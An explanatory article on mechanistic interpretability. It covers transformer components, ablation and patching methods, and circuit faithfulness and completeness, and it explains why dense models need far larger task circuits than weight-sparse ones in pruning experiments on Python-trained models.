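# Why a dense neural network can perform a task without having a small circuit for it among its own neurons

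## Neurons, circuits and ablation in a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying its weights and internal values. Much of their work concerns language models, which take a text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that does one task. If a circuit is small enough, a person can go through it piece by piece. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models contain circuits this small, and the answer depends largely on what one counts as a part and how one removes the rest of the network.

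In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and a string that opens with a double mark must close with a double. Small language models trained on Python code learn to follow this rule reliably. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made it one of twenty test tasks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They deleted as much of each model as they could while the remainder still did the task. Twelve units were enough to close strings in a weight-sparse model, which is trained with most of its weights forced to be exactly zero. In a dense model, where almost all weights are nonzero, the smallest part that could still do the task was about sixteen times larger than in a sparse model of similar general ability, averaged over the tasks. A dense model cut down to the size that suffices in a sparse one will therefore usually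 fail, even though the intact model can do the task.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through it. In symbols,

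r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the attention block added and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the MLP added. At the end, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. One more step is easy to overlook. Before a block reads the stream, a normalization step rescales it to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on everything in the stream, so deleting one part of a network also changes how strongly the surviving parts count.

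Attention blocks move information from one position in the text to another. A block has several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives that position a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j sets how much position i draws on position j, and softmax turns these scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors vⱼ with those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix:

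head output at position i = W_O (Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢᵢvᵢ)

An attention head can close a Python string, for instance, if the query at the last token matches the key at the opening quotation mark and the value there encodes the kind of mark. An attention channel is a single coordinate of a query, key or value vector. Heads often have 64 or 128 channels of each type.

The MLP works on one position at a time, and its units are the neurons. Neuron i has a vector of input weights wᵢ. Its activation is aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x), where x is the rescaled stream and σ is a nonlinear function that lets large positive inputs through almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to about zero. Each neuron also has a fixed vector uᵢ, as long as the stream is wide, which Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, call its output vector. Leaving aside a constant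 term, the block adds to the stream

MLP(x) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the MLP activations, and the sum is the MLP output. The distinction matters because circuits built from activations and circuits built from outputs have very different sizes. The last step of attention has the same form, with each coordinate of the averaged value vector multiplying one column of the output matrix.

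The formula also gives the strength of the link between two neurons in different layers. If neuron s is in an earlier layer than neuron i, it contributes aₛ(wᵢ · uₛ) to the input of neuron i, up to the rescaling. The layers need not be adjacent, because what a neuron adds stays in the stream until something cancels it. In a dense model almost none of these dot products is exactly zero, though Knittel and Pfister found that most are close to zero. There are also very many of them. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Their output vectors therefore have to overlap, which is one source of what researchers call superposition.

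### Nodes, edges and the grain of a circuit

Since every block reads from the residual stream and adds to it, one can draw the whole model as a graph. The nodes are units that an experimenter can keep or remove, and the edges are the connections through which one node affects another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the part responsible for a task.

The person drawing the graph chooses what counts as a node. At the coarsest level in common use, the nodes are whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and an edge stands for any flow of information between two of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts between 234 and 1,188 nodes at this level in models with roughly two to four billion parameters, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the nodes are single MLP neurons. Gao and colleagues use a finer division, in which the nodes are individual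 neurons, individual attention channels, and the individual residual stream coordinates at which a block reads or writes, and an edge is one nonzero entry of a weight matrix. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to one coordinate makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in a dense network connects to every neuron in the next layer, rather than to only a few as in a sparse network.

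A different approach uses learned features as the nodes of the circuit instead of the network's own units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a list that is usually much longer than the vector. The sum doesn't exactly match the vector, so some of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret.

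Node counts also depend on how a study treats token position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, while Gao and colleagues count it as one node and keep or delete it at all positions at once. Saying that a circuit has a hundred nodes, or takes up one percent of a model, means little unless the reader knows the counting convention.

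### Deleting a node

To test a proposed circuit, an experimenter disables, or ablates, every node outside it and runs what remains. Later layers still need an input from each ablated node, so the experimenter replaces its activation with a value that should carry no information about the task. Researchers mainly use three such values.

Arora and colleagues work with sentence pairs such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Imagine a neuron with an activation of 3 on the plural sentence, 1 on the singular one, and 1.8 on average over a large body of text. To test it on "The parents", one can do any of the following:

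- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to 1.8.
- Counterfactual replacement runs the model on "The parent", stores the 1, and writes it into the run on "The parents".

If the preference for "are" over "is" shrinks, the neuron was contributing to it.

Setting the neuron to zero is the simplest choice but the hardest to defend. In the example, the neuron's activation isn't zero on either sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for most activations, and a later layer may depend on a neuron's usual level as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that offset and removes only the variation around it, but it requires choosing which texts to average over. Gao and colleagues average over the general text the model trained on, whereas *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses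 20,000 samples of the input distribution and takes a separate mean for each token position. If all the samples share a property that helps with the task, the mean preserves it.

Counterfactual replacement, often called activation patching, gives each node only values it would really take on some input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it for this reason. But patching tests only the difference between the two inputs. A neuron that signals that a verb comes next has much the same activation after "parent" as after "parents", so swapping the values has little effect, and the neuron keeps contributing to the task without being counted in the circuit. Gao and colleagues had this problem with a task about variable types in Python. Both programs in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the model that carries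 the name forward. They found it much easier to get good scores with patching than with mean ablation, but thought the resulting circuits were worse.

The choice between zero and mean ablation affects circuit size, but not always in the same direction. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which removed whole heads and MLPs, reports that zero ablation led to circuits with more components than mean ablation did, presumably because the zeros pushed later layers outside their normal range. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of the OpenAI work, usually found much smaller circuits with zero ablation. One possible reason is that the OpenAI design keeps only about a quarter of the activations nonzero at any time, so zero is a common value in those models.

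An experimenter also needs to score the model's output. One common score is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. Gao and colleagues require a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86; an even guess between two tokens would give a loss of 0.69. The other common score is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one.

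Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take a separate run of the model for each. Attribution avoids this by estimating a node's contribution as the change in its activation between two inputs multiplied by the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as the activation changes. The imaginary neuron above changes by 2, so if each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the logit difference, its attribution is 0.2. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all nodes. Since the gradient can change between the two activations, a more careful version called integrated gradients averages it over several points between them. Both versions give only estimates, so a circuit chosen by attribution still has to pass an ablation test.

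### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and it performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

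A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and answering with the other. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that fit these steps. They started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for earlier heads that directly affected those already found. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, detect the repetition by another route. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers copy the name mainly when the regular name movers are missing.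 The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

To test the circuit, the researchers mean-ablated all the other heads, taking the means from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no single name was the right answer. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This percentage measures faithfulness. A separate measure, completeness, concerns what the rest of the model can do without the circuit. A different reference sentence would have tested something narrower. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that if one changes only who gives the drink to whom, patching picks out the parts that track the indirect object, whereas changing all the names lets one find and confirm every relevant component.

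IOI remains a standard test. Mueller and colleagues include it in their benchmark, where GPT-2 small names the right person 92% of the time and the far larger Llama-3.1 8B only 71%. (Their measure is stricter than a comparison of two names, since the correct name has to be the model's first choice among all tokens.)

The size of this circuit, though, depends on what is counted. Wang and colleagues put it at 1.1% of the model, counting each head at each token position separately, but it includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. They also left every MLP in place. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The experiment does not show how many of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons the 26 heads need.

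## Performing a task and having a small circuit for it

People who say that a model "can do" a task, as GPT-2 small can do IOI, often slide from one claim to a stronger one without noticing. For a task T, they might mean any of the following:

- The model performs T, giving the right answer reliably on a stated distribution of inputs.
- An analyst can decode information needed for T from some of the model's activations.
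- A certain part of the model is necessary for T: performance collapses if one ablates it.
- A certain part is sufficient for T: performance survives if one ablates everything else.
- A small part is sufficient for T.
- That small part does T in the way the intact model does it.

Each of the first five can be true while the next one down is false.

Decoding usually means training a linear probe, a classifier that predicts something from a weighted sum of activations. Suppose the right answer depends on whether two on-or-off neurons are in different states. A later layer can compute this exactly, but a linear probe on the two neurons gets at most three of the four combinations right. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something similar in a vision transformer that counts the objects in an image without error. Such a model has a vector for each image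 patch and an extra vector, called CLS, from which it computes its answer. In the middle layers, copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such activations only weakly.

In the last layers of the same network, the pattern was reversed. Probes on the object patches recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but replacing those activations left the answer unchanged, so the answer no longer depended on them. Language models also contain information that a probe can read but that has little effect on their output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered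 only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model chose the wrong candidate, a probe on the final residual stream identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

Part of a network can be necessary for a task but far from sufficient. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models decide between living and non-living continuations. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one like "storm". Ablating the 20 top-ranked edges between model components pushed the faithfulness score below 0.1 in every model. But reaching a score of 0.85 with everything else ablated required keeping 1.74% of all edges in Qwen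 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models, which is far more than 20 edges in each case.

A sufficient part doesn't have to be small either. If one neuron in a model isn't used for the task, the rest of the model is a sufficient part nearly as big as the whole. In a less trivial case, 1,000 neurons each add 0.004 to a logit difference of 4. Any 850 of them preserve 85% of the difference, and no smaller set does.

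Finally, a small sufficient part can work differently from the intact model. A circuit for IOI that kept the backup name movers and dropped the regular ones might still complete the sentences, but it would misdescribe how the model normally does so. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

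### Faithfulness and completeness scores

Two scores put numbers on sufficiency and necessity. Arora and colleagues define them as follows. Let m(S) be the average performance, here the logit difference, when one keeps the nodes in S and mean-ablates all the others. M is the set of all nodes, C is the circuit, M∖C is everything outside it, and ∅ is the empty set, so m(∅) is the performance with every node ablated. Then

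faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The second name is confusing, since a circuit is more complete when its score is lower.)

Suppose the intact model prefers "are" to "is" by 5.0 logits on average over a set of plural sentences. This preference is 1.0 with all nodes ablated, 4.4 with only the circuit kept, and 3.0 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is (4.4 − 1.0)/(5.0 − 1.0) = 0.85 and completeness is (3.0 − 1.0)/(5.0 − 1.0) = 0.50. The circuit can produce most of the preference above the 1.0 baseline by itself, but the model without it still produces half. Dividing 4.4 by 5.0 without subtracting the baseline would count the 1.0 that remains with all nodes ablated as part of the circuit's contribution.

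The two scores add up to one only if the contributions of the circuit and the rest of the model are additive. The table below gives invented values for a model that has two halves, A and B, and scores 4 when intact and 0 when both halves are ablated.

| How the halves combine | m(A) | m(B) | Faithfulness of A | Completeness of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does the whole task | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contributions add | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
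| Either half is enough | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The task needs both halves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half A is sufficient but not necessary if either half can perform the task alone, and necessary but not sufficient if both are required. Faithfulness alone cannot distinguish a half that does the whole task from one that the other half could replace perfectly, because both score 1.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found this problem in real circuits. It extracted circuits of up to 50 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories and scored each by the probability of the expected next word. At 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only 11 had a completeness of 0.2 or less, meaning that ablating the circuit cut the word's probability at least fivefold. For words such as "mirror" and "read", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the word kept much of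 its probability when that circuit was ablated. Average faithfulness was 1.01. It can exceed 1 because some neurons outside a circuit may lower the probability of the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore reports a separate measure of necessity called "kill", the effect of patching the circuit itself, on the grounds that components elsewhere may compensate when it is gone. There is also the opposite worry, that removing any large enough set of nodes will do some harm. Li and Subramani correct for this by ablating a random set with the same number of nodes of each type:

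necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 90% intact, 72% without the random set and 18% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.6. In the experiments, circuits of heads and MLP blocks had clearly positive necessity on five of six tasks. On the sixth, Boolean logic, necessity was low, even though the circuits for different inputs contained largely the same components. For IOI, necessity was low when the nodes were single neurons but not when they were heads and blocks.

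### What a circuit's size depends on

One can define the minimal circuit size for a task as

size(D, U, a, p, τ)

the smallest number of units from the set U that one can keep, ablating the rest of U by rule a, while performance p on the inputs D stays within tolerance τ of the intact model's. All five arguments can change the answer, and published studies differ on all of them.

The inputs D are often narrower than the name of the task suggests. The four models in the animacy experiment ranked the right kind of noun higher in both sentences of a pair only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Punzo and colleagues searched for circuits using only pairs the model got right by a clear margin. This is standard practice and a sensible way to study how a model succeeds, but the resulting circuit sizes apply to sentences the model already handles well, not to animacy in general.

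The choice of units U can matter even more. Using the same model, task and attribution method, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller with MLP activations as the units than with the coordinates of the MLP output. The choice of U also determines which parts of the model the experimenter never removes, such as the MLPs in the IOI test.

The ablation rule affects what a circuit has to contain. Under counterfactual replacement, for example, a circuit can leave out whatever the two inputs have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which works with edges instead of nodes, uses a form of counterfactual replacement called resample ablation.

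That work also measures performance p in several ways. It reports the probability of the correct token and whether that token is the model's first choice, in the top five, or in the top ten. It uses "faithfulness" for another quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, for which a perfect score is 0 instead of 1. A circuit that only has to keep the correct token in the top ten can be much smaller than one that has to reproduce all the probabilities.

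The tolerance τ has the most predictable effect, because loosening it can never make the minimal circuit larger. How much the circuit shrinks depends on how evenly the neurons contribute to performance. If 1,000 neurons contribute equally, lowering the share of performance the circuit must retain from 85% to 50% cuts it from 850 neurons to 500. If ten neurons contributed half the performance and the other 990 split the rest equally, the same change would cut the circuit from about 700 neurons to ten. To avoid choosing one tolerance, some researchers average faithfulness over all circuit sizes. *Slaying the Hydra* objects that this gives circuits containing 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as those containing 50% to 51%, even though nearly any ranking of the components has already recovered the behavior at the larger size.

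"The model has no compact circuit for T" is therefore incomplete until all five are specified. A complete claim would be that no set of fewer than 1,000 MLP neurons in this model preserves 85% of the logit difference on these 300 sentence pairs when the other neurons are set to their means over general text. Even this is hard to prove, because there are far too many subsets of neurons to test them all. A circuit chosen by attribution gives an upper bound on the minimum size, but a better search might find a smaller circuit.

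### Why training need not produce a small circuit

Language models learn by adjusting their weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. Two networks that compute the same probabilities have the same loss, however many neurons each one uses. For example, one can replace a neuron with 100 copies that have the same input weights and output vectors a hundredth as long. The copies together add exactly what the single neuron added, so the loss doesn't change. But a circuit that needed one neuron now needs 85 of the copies to preserve 85% of the effect. (Changes of coordinates that leave the output unchanged lead to a similar point about directions in activation space.)

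Weight decay, which most training runs use in addition to the loss, does not necessarily favor using fewer neurons. It steadily shrinks the weights, and in its simplest form amounts to a penalty on the sum of their squares. Take a neuron with the common nonlinearity ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If its input weights and its output vector both have length 1, the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. Now replace it with 100 copies in which both vectors are a tenth as long. Each copy contributes a hundredth of the original output, so the total output is the same. The penalty is still 100 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 2, so weight decay does not favor one neuron over a hundred here, though it does discourage large weights that serve no purpose.

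In some small networks, training distributes a task across many neurons even though nothing explicitly encourages it to. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained networks with a single hidden layer on simple input–output mappings and measured each hidden neuron's share of the total input to an output unit. With 30 hidden neurons, many individual contributions were larger than the total and were cancelled by others, so losing one neuron could change the output drastically. With 100, very few contributions were that large. Adding more neurons than the task required was enough to make each one less important. These networks were tiny by present standards and used a different nonlinearity, so they illustrate a tendency that language models may not share.

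There are better reasons to expect some structure at the level of neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons different from arbitrary directions in the same space. Optimizers such as Adam also scale each weight's updates separately. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for near-perfect scores on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and they suggest that recent architectures may favor sparse activity. Gated MLPs, which multiply each neuron's activation by a second learned value, may let a model store more features without losing sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks.

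These arguments can explain why some tasks have small neuron circuits, but they don't imply that every task has one. For instance, a mixture-of-experts model limits which neurons can be active on a given token, but that limit may still leave many thousands available, and other tokens in the same task may use different experts. Researchers therefore need to measure circuit size for each task, and failing to find a small circuit doesn't conflict with anything known about training.

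### What damage shows about location

Neuropsychologists faced the same inference problem long before anyone ablated a language model, when they studied patients with brain damage to work out which parts of the mind were separate. The evidence they valued most was the double dissociation, in which one patient does much worse on task 1 than on task 2 and another patient shows the reverse. Bullinaria cites two patients with reading disorders. One could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. The natural conclusion was that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word.

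Plaut (1995) showed in *Double dissociation without modularity* that a network without such modules could produce the same pattern. The network, which Plaut had built earlier with Tim Shallice, learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections ran from the letters toward units for meaning, and another ran to and from "clean-up" units that corrected errors in the meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the clean-up units could help them more. Damaging the connections from the letters mostly hurt abstract words, and damaging the clean-up connections mostly hurt concrete words. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have damage in the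 same place. Plaut warned about single-case studies because lesions of equal size had varying effects.

Malharin and colleagues then tried a simpler network, with one layer of units for letters and one for meaning. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning again left some copies worse on abstract words and others worse on concrete ones. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer produced deficits only for concrete words, which the researchers took as a sign of partial modularity. The location of the damage therefore had some effect on which deficits appeared, but the deficit in a single damaged network did not reliably show where the damage was.

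Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two damaged pathways contributed to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so damaging them unsurprisingly had different effects. Bullinaria also warns that small networks can produce dissociations in arbitrary directions because single neurons matter too much, and that such dissociations tend to disappear in larger networks. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, agrees that a double dissociation cannot in general reveal modules, but he thinks even a single dissociation is useful evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it.

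Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the method on a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, with its 3,510 switching transistors, and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as failed if the system did not draw its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two failed for 200, one failed for 186, and the damage had no effect for 1,565.

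Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the lost operation before its first frame. They suggest the experiment would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing, in effect choosing a narrower task. The results also depend on the type of damage and the measure of success, so forcing transistors off or requiring a full minute of play could have given different lists.

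Every game needs the same 1,560 transistors, or 44% of the chip. Any set of transistors sufficient to start Donkey Kong must include all of them, unless disabling more transistors can repair a game that disabling one broke. By that measure, the chip has no small circuit for the game. Engineers can still explain how the game runs because they describe the chip in terms of registers and adders, each made of many transistors.

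## The pruning test and the gap between dense and weight-sparse models

Researchers can train a neural network again under a new constraint and check whether its circuits shrink. In work presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Gao and colleagues did this by limiting how many weights could be nonzero. They then ran the same search for small circuits on the constrained models and on ordinary dense ones.

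### Training with few nonzero weights

The models are small transformers built much like GPT-2. Most have 8 layers, a residual stream 2,048 coordinates wide and a context of at most 256 tokens. Their training data was Python code generated by GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, with 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues included the simple code hoping that interesting circuits would appear in smaller models, but did not test whether it helped.

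Training is standard except that, after every update, the procedure sets all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. The optimizer still computes updates for the zeroed entries, so a weight can become nonzero again if it grows large enough to displace another. The procedure keeps every weight at first, then steadily lowers the fraction to its final value over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The procedure also keeps only the largest quarter of activations at each point where a block reads, computes or writes.

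One component stays dense. It is a table that adjusts the logits based only on the most recent token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

The constraint discourages a model from spreading a computation or concept across many neurons or coordinates. Ordinary training doesn't penalize splitting a neuron into 100 weaker copies, but here the copies would use 100 times as many nonzero weights, and the model has a fixed number of them. Similarly, if a model encoded the type of a quotation mark across 500 coordinates of the residual stream, a neuron would need 500 nonzero input weights to read all of it. According to OpenAI, each neuron in the sparse models has only a few dozen connections, whereas a neuron in a dense model of this width has 2,048 input weights, not counting its output weights.

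### Twenty tasks and a learned mask

In each of the twenty test tasks, the model has to choose between two possible continuations of a piece of Python. Besides the quotation-mark task, the tasks include bracket counting, in which the model has to close a list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. In a third task, the model has to follow the variable name `current` with `.add` if the program earlier defined it as a set, and with `+=` if the program defined it as a string. The two programs in a pair differ only in that definition.

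For each task, the search looks for the smallest group of nodes that can make the choice with a cross-entropy loss of 0.15. Every node i, whether a neuron, an attention channel, or a residual stream read or write, has an adjustable number τᵢ between −1 and 1. The mask value mᵢ is 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the node's activation xᵢ becomes

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the node's mean over the general training text. Deleting a node thus means mean-ablating it. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position, so Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as global, in contrast to methods that build a new circuit for each prompt.

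The search then adjusts all the τᵢ together by gradient descent to minimize

task loss + λk

where k is the number of nodes kept and λ sets the price of a node. With λ at 0.0001, the value from which the tuning starts, deleting a node pays off if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001.

Gradient descent can't optimize τᵢ directly because the step from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network still uses the true step when it runs forward, but the gradients are computed using the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. For example, a node with τᵢ = −0.1 is off, but the surrogate slope there is about 0.25, so the gradient still estimates whether switching the node back on would help. This estimate is biased, but it lets the search evaluate all nodes at once.

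After the mask has settled, the researchers vary the number of nodes until the loss is exactly 0.15, and they rescale and shift the circuit's logits to get the lowest loss. Suppose a circuit always gives the right token a higher logit than the wrong one, but only by 0.5. The right token then gets a probability of 0.62, for a loss of 0.47, and the circuit fails. Multiplying its logits by four raises the difference to 2.0 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so it passes. The test therefore measures whether a circuit can distinguish the two cases, and a circuit can pass without matching the intact model's confidence. Gao and colleagues write that it's unclear whether this adjustment of the logits is principled in general.

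The search also has many settings, such as λ, the learning rate and the initial noise in the τᵢ. An automatic tuner chose them separately for each combination of model and task, using 32 rounds of 8 pruning runs, or 256 runs per task and 5,120 for all twenty. The first rounds generally found poor circuits, and the last rounds found far better ones. Dense and sparse models received the same tuning, which supports the comparison between them. But any single failure to find a small circuit is weaker evidence that none exists, because someone who stopped after the first few rounds would have concluded that the circuits were much larger than they are.

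### An earlier search in BERT

Learned masks of this kind go back to *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), which applied them to BERT, a dense language model that produces a vector for each word of a text. Cao, Sanh and Rush wanted an alternative to ordinary probes, which may learn a task themselves instead of showing what the model has learned. Their method deletes parts of BERT until what remains does a linguistic task: labelling parts of speech, finding the grammatical links between words, or recognizing names of people, places and organizations.

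They used a different trick to get around the step function. Each mask value is random during training, and the search adjusts how likely it is to be on. It draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and computes

S = sigmoid((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1))

where θ is the adjustable number and β controls how sharp the transition is. The stretching in the second line means that Z is exactly 0 whenever S is below 1/12 and exactly 1 whenever S is above 11/12. Between those values, Z changes smoothly with θ, so gradients can pass. A penalty on the probability that Z is nonzero pushes the search toward smaller subnetworks. Gao and colleagues tried a similar method for pruning and could not get it to beat their own.

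As a control, Cao and colleagues also applied the method to copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. The table gives their scores in percent when the mask kept or removed whole neurons.

| Task | Trained BERT | Only the embeddings trained | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical links | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

For grammatical links and names, the trained network did far better than the random one, so most of what the mask found came from BERT's training. For parts of speech the gap was smaller, and the search reached 71.5% even on the random network. Some of that score comes from the classifier that Cao and colleagues trained on top of the subnetwork to read off the answers. The pruning test for the Python models has no such classifier and adjusts only the scale and offset of the logits, so it is less likely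 to create an ability the model lacked. It could still do so to some extent, because choosing among many thousands of nodes is a form of fitting.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

On average, the dense model's circuits had 16 times as many edges as the sparse model's. The two models had the same pretraining loss, so they predicted ordinary Python equally well. The gap was about the same at any task loss.

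The average is a geometric mean over the twenty tasks, so a single huge circuit can't dominate it. For example, three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges have an ordinary mean of 370 but a geometric mean of 100. A ratio of 16 between two geometric means is a typical ratio for a task, though the ratio could be 4 on one task and 64 on another.

The dense model's circuits also reached the target loss, and Gao and colleagues could make circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges. Their chart of the comparison covers circuits with 256 to 65,536 edges. Even the largest of these would be less than 7% of a network with only a million weights, so a reader who considers 7% of a network compact could say that the dense model has compact circuits too. The experiment therefore shows a difference in degree between the two kinds of model and does not establish a size at which a circuit stops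 existing.

The tokens that are hard for a sparse model are mostly also hard for a dense model, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights. This makes it less likely that the sparse models have small circuits only because they learned a cruder version of Python.

Learned masks also produced much smaller circuits than attribution at every target loss. Circuit sizes from two studies are therefore hard to compare if one used attribution and the other used a learned mask.

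To test necessity, the researchers ablated only the circuit. Performance on the task collapsed, and it got slightly worse as the ablated circuit grew. This rules out the possibility that the rest of the network can do the task just as well. A smaller experiment on a different kind of text gave less clear results. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 small as a baseline for their method. On two of four tasks, one of them IOI, ablating the selected channels did almost no harm or improved the score. However, about a third of this model's weights were nonzero, its activations were not sparse, and the team chose the channels by attribution. Any of these differences from the Python experiment could explain the result, so it doesn't refute the Python finding. It does suggest that reproducing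 that finding may require high sparsity or a careful search.

Gao and colleagues also varied the models' sparsity and width, training models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly ten million to a billion weights in total, counting the zeros. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed width made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. The wider model spreads those weights over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer, and training can place them in more positions.

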